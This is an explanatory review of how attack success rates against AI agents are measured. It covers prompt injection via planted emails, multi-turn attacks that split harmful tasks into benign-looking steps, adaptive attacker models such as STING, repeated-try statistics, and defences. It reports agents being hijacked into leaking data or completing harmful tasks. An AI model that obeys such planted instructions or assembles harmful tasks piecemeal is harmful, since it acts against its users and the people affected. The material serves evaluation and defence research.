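# Testing attacks on AI agents over many turns, across agent frameworks and in production-like environments

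## Attacks on AI agents and how their success is counted

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, data and memory so that it can carry out tasks, not just write about them. Agents now work with emails, websites and code repositories on their users' behalf. This access makes agents worth attacking because anyone who controls one can send mail in its user's name, copy files or move money. Researchers and developers therefore test agents by attacking them, which they call red teaming, and usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR).

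Two parts of an agent affect that percentage. The backbone model is the language model inside the agent. The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Papers also call the framework a harness or a scaffold.

### An office assistant at work

A hypothetical office assistant can search and read an employee's email, write to her calendar, open files on a shared drive and send messages. The employee, Dana, asks it to find the latest invoice from the printing supplier and put the due date in her calendar. The framework combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and Dana's request into one long text, which it passes to the backbone model.

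The model can only produce text, so it searches the mailbox by writing a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names the email search tool and the search terms. The framework reads the line, checks that the assistant may use this tool, runs the search and appends the results to the text. The model takes this longer text as input and proposes to open the newest invoice. The framework opens it and appends the contents, the model proposes a calendar entry, and the framework creates it. When the model produces an answer with no tool call, the framework shows the answer to Dana and the loop ends. Commercial agents are more elaborate, but *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of agent misuse, ran its agents on little more than this loop.

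An attacker can attack the assistant in two ways. One is direct misuse, where the attacker is the user. For example, Dana, or someone with her password, asks the assistant to send the firm's customers false bank details. The model should refuse, and an attack that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak.

In indirect prompt injection, Dana is the victim. The attacker sends her an email that looks like an invoice, with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. When Dana asks about the due date, the assistant opens the email, and the framework appends its contents, including the planted instruction, to the text that holds her request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to this mixture, because a language model works on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation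 (CAISI) calls this attack agent hijacking. The assistant should finish Dana's task and ignore the planted instruction, so a refusal is the wrong outcome.

### Turns, attempts and steps

Three units of measurement are easy to confuse.

- A turn is one message to the agent and its reply, within a conversation the agent remembers. If Dana adds "make it a day earlier", that is a second turn.
- A step is one action of the agent, such as a tool call, while it works on a task. Dana's first request took three steps (search, open, create) inside one turn.
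- An attempt is one try by the attacker against a fresh session, of which the agent remembers nothing afterwards. An attacker who mails a reworked fake invoice every morning, each of which the assistant opens in a new session, makes one attempt a day. Some papers call this a round.

Papers use "multi-turn" in different senses. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which presents a prompt injection defence, uses it for agents that take many steps on one request. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) use it in the subtitle of *Adaptive Adversaries*, which presents a benchmark where the attacker gets up to 15 rounds. Each round is against a fresh session by default, so the rounds are separate attempts. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the word in two senses in one paper. Their tasks require "multi-turn" tool calls, but they list not considering multi-turn attacks as a limitation.

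Over several turns, an attacker can build on what the agent has already agreed to, but earlier messages, including suspicious ones, also remain in the model's context. Over several separate attempts, only the attacker carries information from one attempt to the next.

### What the success rate measures

The ASR is the number of successes divided by the number of attacked cases:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

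Here $N$ is the number of cases, and $c_i$ is 1 if the attacker met the goal in case $i$ and 0 otherwise. If testers plant fake invoices in 200 sessions and the agent sends out the customer list in 14 of them, the ASR is 7%. The judge is the rule, program or model that sets each $c_i$. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gave essentially this definition for chatbots.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are easy to calculate but hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate. It accurately describes the cases tested, but using it to call one system safer than another means making an inference about a much larger population of attacks. For that inference to hold, both ASRs must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity validly. They give the analogy of a clinical trial that compares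 three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. No medical journal would accept that comparison, yet they find equally mismatched ones in well-cited jailbreak studies.

For agents, a usable ASR comes with at least six pieces of information.

- The attacker: what it knows, and whether it learns. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does, while a frozen attack is a recording that testers replay without change. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the strongest ready-made attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 11% of cases. The strongest attack that red teamers developed for that particular model succeeded in 81%.
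- The budget: how many turns, attempts, strategies or queries the attacker may use. CAISI also took five attacker goals with an average ASR of 57% and tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average to 80%. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, allow up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each and count a case as a success if any one strategy works, so a single success may have taken close to a hundred turns.
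- The backbone model. In AgentHarm, with no jailbreak at all, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of malicious tasks and Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3%.
- The agent framework, down to the system prompt. In *Render Before Reading*, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an ASR of zero under the default system prompt. The logs showed that the agent had often just put off financial actions for which it lacked details. The experimenters switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.
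- The environment: which tools, data and tasks the agent has. In AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the simulated Slack workspace, where attackers control much of what the tools return, and one attacker goal in the travel agency never succeeded.
- The judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the response they let a model generate could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge merely searched for certain strings.

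The number of cases used to calculate an attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo also varies. The benchmark began with 629 attacked cases, and version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The main fixed-attack test in *Render Before Reading* used 130 of that version's cases. Papers can report results from any of these sets as "ASR on AgentDojo".

The attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with benign-task success, also called utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. An agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%, and some defences reduce both figures. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the ASR of AgentDojo's standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but benign-task success fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

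The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeeded on a source agent that also succeed on a different agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) treats transfer separately from adaptive attacks. Its adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, while its transfer attacker gets no queries and reuses web pages optimised against another agent.

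### How testing came to rely on single prompts

HarmBench is one of three benchmarks from 2024 that set the pattern for how successful attacks are counted. Mazeika and colleagues built it because earlier work on automated attacks used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. HarmBench standardises the test with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, and a response length of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Mazeika and colleagues used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Each test case is an input that receives one response, which the judge then classifies. This makes large comparisons possible but does not allow the attacker to send a second message.

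AgentHarm brought the approach to agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by leaving out details or adding a hint about which tool to call first. The tools are imitations with no outside effect, so the email tool returns a confirmation but sends nothing. Most of the scoring uses hand-written checks with partial credit, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order or sent the message to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The resulting harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed, so it should not be listed in a table next to ASRs. It can show that an agent agreed to help but did the task badly, which an ASR based on refusals would miss.

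In AgentHarm, the user sends one prompt and no further messages. A single fixed jailbreak template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score on the benchmark from 13.5% to 68.7%. Running the public test set with GPT-4o in 2024 took about ten minutes and cost $1 to $4, which partly explains the format's appeal.

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests injection attacks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). It pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents of the time in less than 25% of cases.

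*AgentDojo* argues that a defence that stops one specific attack is very easy to build, so the benchmark was designed to let others add adaptive attacks rather than rely on a fixed set. Some researchers have added them, but the supplied attack remains in use. *SecOPD* and *Heads of Security* (2026), which both propose new defences, used it in their AgentDojo evaluations. The supplied attack no longer separates strong agents from weak ones very well. In *AutoDojo*, its overall success rate stayed below 10% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place. With the PIGuard filter, the success rate was 0.0%, but newly generated attacks got through in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the banking environment.

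### The 2024 study of human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was the first large challenge to single-prompt testing, and it studied chatbots. Experienced red teamers used a chat window to test four defences built on Llama 3 8B against 240 HarmBench behaviours. The first person had 30 minutes per behaviour. If that person got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as a success only if human review and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

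For comparison, the defences were tested against six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn. In the third column below, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human attackers, several turns allowed | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
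| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (from the defence's own paper) | 0.0% (same) |

RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activations, LAT applies adversarial training to them, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even when it is partway through a harmful answer. In their abstract, Li and colleagues report over 70% ASR against defences that report single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but not of RR, which held in nearly half the cases, or DERTA, which was already weak against automated attacks. The CYGNET comparison is the least exact of the four because its automated figures come from another team's set-up, possibly with a different system prompt.

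The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the extra turns, because it changed several things at once. It compared people holding conversations with programs sending single prompts. Up to three people could start afresh on the same behaviour, and they could adjust the randomness of the model's replies. Of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks, 91.62% took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the red teamers to try with only one, an experiment that Li and colleagues leave to future work. Other differences favoured the automated attacks. Two of them had access to the model's weights, which the humans lacked, and the rules for confirming a human success were stricter. The study still undermines the conclusion that a model is safe because it has a single-digit ASR from automated attacks, since human red teamers succeeded in half to nearly nine-tenths of cases.

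The targets were chat models without tools. The study therefore doesn't show how much extra turns would help an attacker against an agent like Dana's, compared with spending the same effort on fresh attempts. Agents also raise two questions that chat models don't. The first is what the framework changes when the backbone model stays the same, since an attack success rate of zero under one system prompt may only mean that the agent did nothing. The second is what a test with a simulated mailbox, which never sends email, misses about an assistant connected to a real one.

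## Attacks spread over a conversation

An agent that refuses a harmful task given in one message may still carry it out when the task is split across several. A single-turn attack usually puts the harmful intent in one prompt, where the model has a fair chance of recognising it. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn jailbreaks into their components, describes how attackers avoid this by spreading the objective over the conversation, so that each prompt may look benign while the accumulated context steers the model towards an unsafe response.

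Suppose someone with Dana's password wants to wipe the firm's shared drive. The office assistant would probably refuse a plain instruction to delete everything. But it might agree to list the folders and, a few messages later, to clear out the items on that list. Both requests are routine, and the second doesn't mention the drive, so the harm is visible only when the two are read together.

The assistant's earlier replies help the attacker here because the list of folders is now in the model's context, and the attacker can refer to it without naming anything. Some attacks on chatbots rely almost entirely on building up context this way. ActorAttack, for example, asks a chain of about five questions on a person, organisation or event connected with the harmful goal. According to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), which uses ActorAttack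 as a comparison, each question is innocuous on its own.

Agents give the attacker another route because the effects of their actions last. Files that an agent writes and settings that it changes in one turn remain in later turns, so the harm can lie in the files and systems without appearing in any message. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot in fragments also has to put them together, whereas an agent can do that itself.

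*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that attackers can also compress a multi-turn attack into a single prompt. To find out what the turns contribute, testers have to send the same pieces both over several turns and in a single prompt.

*Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, compares agents' responses to the same sub-requests sent in one prompt, one per turn in a single conversation, or spread over independent sessions. The single prompt had the lowest ASR on average, although results varied considerably by model and task. Among the failed attacks, refusals were most common with the single prompt and least common with separate sessions. The experimenters hypothesise that a model can recognise the purpose more easily when it sees the full chain of requests. In a multi-turn conversation, the model sees the full chain only by the last turn,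 when the agent has already done most of the work.

### Prepared sequences against agents with tools

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents with tools receive a harmful task in pieces. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 study of human attackers.) Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, starts from 365 harmful tasks, each a single request. Almost all come from earlier benchmarks, though the 15 tasks for the note-taking service Notion were harmless until the team rewrote them. Of the rest, 140 use a web browser, 70 a terminal, 70 a file system and 70 a PostgreSQL database.

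Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven messages (3.19 on average) with the same objective. About 70% of the sequences use what Li, Yu and colleagues call addition, which keeps the harmful task whole but hides it behind an extra layer, such as another name or a file, and triggers it in a later message. The other 30% use decomposition, which splits the task into subtasks that look benign individually. The agent then combines them or carries them out in order. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reuses the benchmark and describes it as a decomposition attack with no individually harmful turn. That description fits the decomposition sequences, but a single message in an addition sequence can contain the whole harmful task in disguise.

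Claude wrote every message in each sequence before the test began, so the second message is the same whether the agent complied with the first, misunderstood it or objected. A refusal at any turn counts as a refusal of the whole task. An attacker who could rephrase after a refusal would presumably do better.

The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework for software-development agents, with six backbone models. GPT-4.1 judged whether each run had completed the task, refused it or failed for some other reason. The attack success rate rose for every model when the task was spread over several turns.

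| Backbone model | Rise in ASR (points) | Fall in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Seed-1.6 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 8.8 | 6.0 |

ASR rose by about 16 points on average. (In their text, Li, Yu and colleagues give 12 points for Seed-1.6, which matches its fall in refusals, not the rise in ASR that they plot.) For five of the six models, refusals fell by slightly more than ASR rose, so the drop in refusals could account for the whole increase. For the sixth, DeepSeek v3.2, part of the increase came from a drop in failed runs, which suggests that some tasks became easier for it when split into smaller pieces.

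A small rise in attack success rate (ASR) from single-turn to multi-turn attacks does not show that a model is safe. DeepSeek v3.2's ASR rose from about 77% to 85.4%, but it had little room to rise further. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR rose from 44.7% to about 72%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest multi-turn ASR in every class of sequence.

The method of rewriting made little difference. Li, Yu and colleagues sort the sequences by format (addition or decomposition) and by whether they work through data files or the state of the system. The four groups have average ASRs between 67.9% and 73.7%, while individual models range from 32.5% to 93.5%. The team concludes that agents are most vulnerable to attacks on the state of the system, but the figures support this only for decomposition. Among the addition sequences, those that used files had a slightly higher ASR. The choice of tool mattered more than the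 method of rewriting. ASR rose by 28.8 points on terminal tasks but only 8.2 points on browser tasks, probably because terminal commands are easy to chain.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest rise, but it also wrote the attacks. In a check on 100 tasks, it completed 88% of the sequences it had written and 74% of those written by Qwen3-Coder. Gemini 3 Flash completed 81% of both sets. The sample is small, but Claude may be more likely to complete sequences it wrote, which would overstate its vulnerability relative to the other models.

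Li, Yu and colleagues also varied the number of turns, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 tasks. In one version, a model split each task into more parts, and ASR rose from 14.3% in the shortest conversations to 58.6% at ten turns. In the other, they kept the harmful messages the same and inserted simple, unrelated tasks between them. This also raised ASR, though by less, so length alone seems to have some effect. However, one model and 70 tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

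MT-AgentRisk has two strengths as a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It uses the same goals for both, and it has one prepared sequence per task, so the multi-turn figure isn't the best of several tries. Its weakness is that rewriting a single-turn attack as a multi-turn one changes the wording as well as the number of messages. A harmful command inside a file might get past the agent in a single message too, and the main comparison has no condition that sends the rewritten pieces together, as *Magnet* did. The judge seems adequate. Human reviewers checked roughly 300 attacks that it labelled successful and agreed on 93.5% of them, although this check can't reveal successful attacks that the judge missed.

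LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that checks both prompts and actions, did little to stop the sequences. On a sample of 100 tasks, it lowered ASR from 88% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 81% to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. The team's own defence, ToolShield, has the agent try out a new tool in a sandbox before deployment and write down what can go wrong. With those notes in context, Claude's ASR fell to 15% and Gemini's to 57%. Claude's success rate on 170 benign tasks barely changed (95.3% without the notes and 94.1% with them). Claude could evidently refuse most of the harmful tasks once it had a description of the danger.

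### A simulated user who adapts

A prepared script doesn't capture how a persistent person would respond to a refusal. STING, an automated attacker built by Talokar and colleagues, simulates a user who responds to the agent. In their ICML 2026 summary, they say they aim to measure how much nudging an agent needs before it complies, as well as whether its safeguards fail.

STING works through a harmful goal as follows.

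1. A strategist model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the goal into phases that the agent can carry out one after another.
2. An attacker model plays the persona and sends a message aimed at the first phase.
3. A refusal detector checks the agent's reply. If it finds no refusal, another checker decides whether the reply completed the phase.
4. The attacker receives the verdict with a reason. It then moves to the next phase or tries the same one again, for example with a more innocent framing after a refusal or a more specific request after a vague answer.
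5. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase.

STING tries each strategy for up to ten turns and stops at the first success. If a strategy fails, STING starts a new conversation with a different persona and plan. Each strategy is therefore one attempt of several turns.

Talokar and colleagues ran STING on the 176 prompts in AgentHarm's public test set, which consist of 44 malicious tasks in four wordings each. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the strategies and Qwen3-Next played the other roles. The table gives AgentHarm's harm score, which allows partial credit.

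| Backbone model | Single prompt | STING, up to 10 strategies | STING, up to 5 strategies | X-Teaming, up to 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 67.8 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 29.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 28.0 | 2.2 |

With ten strategies, the score roughly doubled for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose by about ten points for GPT-5.1 and by five for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's increase is within the margin of error, which is about six points on each of its scores.

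For each prompt, STING's score is the highest from up to ten strategies. The single-turn baseline appears to have had only one try per prompt, since Talokar and colleagues used the original AgentHarm prompts and mention no repeats. The best of ten scores can never be lower than the first, so some increase was likely even if the extra turns contributed nothing. Going from five strategies to ten raised the score by 3.3 to 4.9 points, depending on the model. STING's score after one strategy would be the closest match to the single-turn baseline, but the published harm scores start at five strategies.

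Repeating each single prompt word for word would not have made the comparison fair, because most of the target models ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. A fair single-turn baseline would need ten different wordings of each prompt, written by a model as capable as STING's strategist. The experiment shows that a persistent attacker with many conversations gets much more out of most agents than one plain request does, but it can't show how much of that gain comes from spreading the attack over several turns.

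X-Teaming, in the last column of the table, also attacks over several turns and had up to five strategies, yet it scored below the single prompts on all five models. It was designed to get harmful text out of chatbots, whereas AgentHarm mostly scores tool calls, and a conversation can produce a lot of compliant text without any tool calls. STING instructs its attacker to treat a phase as complete only when the agent has performed it, and to press for action when the agent only talks. The comparison was not quite even, since X-Teaming used Qwen3-Next in every role, including the planning that Gemini 3 Pro did for STING. Even so, taking several turns is clearly no advantage if the conversation doesn't lead the agent to act.

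STING also measures attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts for which the agent completed every phase of some strategy. ASR and the harm score can move in opposite directions. When the AgentHarm prompts included hints about which tools to call, GPT-5.1's harm score rose from 31.4% to 36.7%, but its ASR fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. Talokar and colleagues suggest that some agents completed a phase from their own knowledge without using a tool, which counts as completion in STING but earns little credit under AgentHarm's scoring.

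Changing the language gave the attacker no consistent advantage, although earlier studies of chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues ran STING against three of the models in seven languages, including Urdu and Telugu. For each model, the highest and lowest harm scores were less than nine points apart. The agents did about equally well on benign tasks in all seven languages, so poor language skills are unlikely to have masked a larger effect.

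The defence results fit the idea that the harm is hard to see in any one message. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, checked each user message separately and reduced STING's harm score on Qwen3-Next by only 3.8% in English. A short system prompt told the agent to refuse if the request or the conversation as a whole clearly revealed a harmful plan. It reduced the harm score by 38.9%, but also reduced performance on benign tasks by 5.7%. Talokar and colleagues don't report how the same prompt affects single harmful requests, so part of the improvement may come from general caution.

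### Fifteen chat models under both kinds of attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. They tested the models without the system prompts, content filters or other software that a finished product would add, so the results are about chat models, not agents.

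Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for Amazon's Nova Micro. In the multi-turn attacks, where the attacker could adapt, ASR ranged from 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (points) |
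|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The single-turn and multi-turn tests rank the models differently. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn ASR of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn ASR. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower single-turn ASR than Nova 2 Lite but a much higher multi-turn ASR.

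All three Nova models were weaker against single prompts than against conversations, which fits poorly with Cisco's conclusion. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use". On these figures, an attacker facing Nova Lite would do better with single prompts. The title's "collapse" is also a strong word, since eight of the 15 models had a multi-turn ASR below 17%.

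Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast. It had much less effect on GPT-5.1 under STING, where the model's harm score in English was 34.1% with no reasoning, 30.3% at medium effort and 31.5% at high effort. The type of attack mattered less than the model, as in MT-AgentRisk. Conley and Chang divide the multi-turn attacks into five families, with average ASRs ranging from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, the ASRs of the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

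A bigger problem for the comparison is that the single prompts and the conversations may have had different goals. Conley and Chang never say the goals were the same, and they label and count the two sets separately. The categories they highlight also differ. They include hate speech, profanity and specialised advice for the single-turn tests, and murder, prompt extraction and branded content for the multi-turn tests. The Cisco team also deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Differences between a model's single-turn and multi-turn results could therefore reflect easier or harder goals as well as the extra turns. This could also explain part of the change in ranking, since a model that readily produces profanity but refuses requests about murder would look weak in the single-turn test and strong in the multi-turn test.

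The unit of measurement also differs. The multi-turn ASR is the share of 6,986 attacks that succeeded, and those attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack could therefore be higher than the published rate.

Chat results are a poor guide to how the same model will do as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a multi-turn ASR of 12.97% in Cisco's chat test and about 72% as an OpenHands agent in MT-AgentRisk. The two tests used different goals, attackers and judges, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone. But a developer who relied on the Cisco figure would have badly underestimated how often the OpenHands agent completes a harmful task.

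*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did match the goals, again with chat models, by generating single prompts for the same harmful intents as its multi-turn conversations. The conversations had a higher ASR, and the gap widened as the number of turns grew. In the five categories where single prompts had done worst, the paper reports increases of up to 44.8% with six turns.

However, the way the attacks were selected favours the conversations. Song and colleagues built their benchmark from conversations that had already succeeded against a set of test models, and they describe no such selection for the single prompts. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn results also exaggerates the increase, because some of those results will have been low by chance. The choice of judge could change the figures just as much. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the benchmark's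 first-try ASR was 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

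## More turns or more tries

A ten-message conversation lets an attacker build on the model's earlier replies and also gives them ten chances to send something that works. Most studies that report a higher ASR over several turns measure both effects together. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attacker for chatbots, reports an ASR of 86% over five turns and 35% with a single turn, and attributes the improvement to the adaptive exchange. But the conversation may have added nothing, because five unrelated prompts that each worked 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of cases.

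If attackers succeed because they get many tries, a developer can limit them, for example by locking an account after several refusals. If attackers succeed because the conversation misleads the model or gradually makes it less likely to refuse, the developer needs a safeguard that examines the whole conversation.

### How small chances add up

Take the attacker who mails a reworked fake invoice to Dana's office assistant every morning. Each invoice has a probability $p$ of success. A single invoice fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

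$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2% and 15 mornings, this comes to 26%. For the same assistant, a tester who sent one invoice per case would report an ASR of about 2%, and a tester who sent 15 would report 26%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with the average success rate of a benchmark whose tasks are unequal overestimates the result. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 4% per try and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is still 2%. After 15 tries, the attacker has broken 46% of the first half and none of the second, or 23% overall. The overestimate grows with the number of tries. After 100, equal tasks would give 87% and the unequal ones 49%, and the unequal set can never pass 50%. No mixture with the same average does better than equal tasks, because an extra point of $p$ raises the chance of success less the higher $p$ already is.

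*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in real data from best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends many variations of a prompt and keeps the first success. On each of 159 HarmBench prompts, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all prompts, that chance shrank much more slowly for most models, roughly as a power law, because a small share of the prompts were very resistant. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which the average shrank faster because the attack broke every prompt within the allowed number of tries.

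*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, but treats the explanation based on unequal success rates as well established. Either way, calculating the ASR after 15 tries requires estimating the success rate for each case separately, because the average ASR after one try isn't enough.

Repeated tries can raise ASR by quite different amounts on two systems with the same single-try ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average single-try ASR hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. This spread matters because repeating a prompt that works one time in ten makes a success much more likely, while repeating one that always or never works makes no difference.

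The tries also have to be different from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) discusses the usual way to estimate a best-of-$n$ result from stored data. If a tester has $M$ stored tries, of which $s$ succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $n$ contains a success is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{n}\bigg/\binom{M}{n}$$

This is exact for any stored tries, but it describes what an attacker would achieve with $n$ tries only if the stored ones are genuinely different. They weren't in one part of the paper's experiment, where the attack had a single fixed prompt for each goal and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 tries differed only through small irregularities in how the server batched requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing by the number of tries. A median close to 1 means the tries really varied.

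### Fifteen rounds against fresh sessions

Jain and colleagues built their benchmark around an attacker who learns over repeated tries. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model has a job, such as assessing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls some of the text the model reads, such as one vendor's answer to a questionnaire. Code checks the model's output for a specific failure. In the vendor scenario, the attacker succeeds if that vendor gets a security score of at least 70. Eleven scenarios test indirect prompt injection, six test leaks of private data, and the other four cover insecure output, the software supply chain and extraction of the system prompt. The model has no tools to run, so the benchmark tests what an agent would decide or disclose, not what it would do to a real system.

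A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends early if an attack succeeds. In each round, the attacker, also a language model, writes a message, which the defender receives in a fresh session. The attacker sees the reply and the result of the check before writing its next message. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, giving nine pairings. There were five battles per scenario for each pairing, 945 in total.

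Jain and colleagues scored the same battles at several cutoffs, as if the attacker had stopped earlier.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as defender | GPT-5.4 as defender | Gemini 2.5 Pro as defender | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

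(The ICML 2026 abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Those figures come from an earlier version of the paper.)

The last five rounds added 23 successes, so the 15-round figures aren't an upper limit. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 rounds to save computation. The cutoff also affects which model looks safer. Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher ASR than GPT-5.4 at three, five and ten rounds, but a lower one at 15. The difference at 15 isn't statistically significant, so the two models are best treated as tied.

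The matrix can't show whether the attackers learned anything, because repetition alone could explain the rise from 0.3% to 11.4%. If every round had the same success rate as the first, the formula would give only about 5% after 15 rounds. But the first-round rate rests on three successes in 945 battles, and a true rate of 0.9% would also be compatible with the data. Fifteen independent tries at 0.9% would give about 13%.

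Success rates varied widely between scenarios. Six scenarios produced no successes in 45 battles each, while the support-ticket scenario alone produced 30 of the 108 successes. The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender. As the attacker, Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as using the best single attacker, but took three times as many battles.

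The first row of the table gives the ASR for the opening round of a 15-round battle, which is not the same as the ASR of single-turn attacks. The attacker has seen nothing of the defender at that point and can use the round as a probe, because it has 14 more. An attacker with only one message to send would prepare it differently, perhaps after practising on another copy of the model. The low first-round ASR is also partly a product of the scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised during development with several aims, including allowing successful attacks to emerge over multiple rounds.

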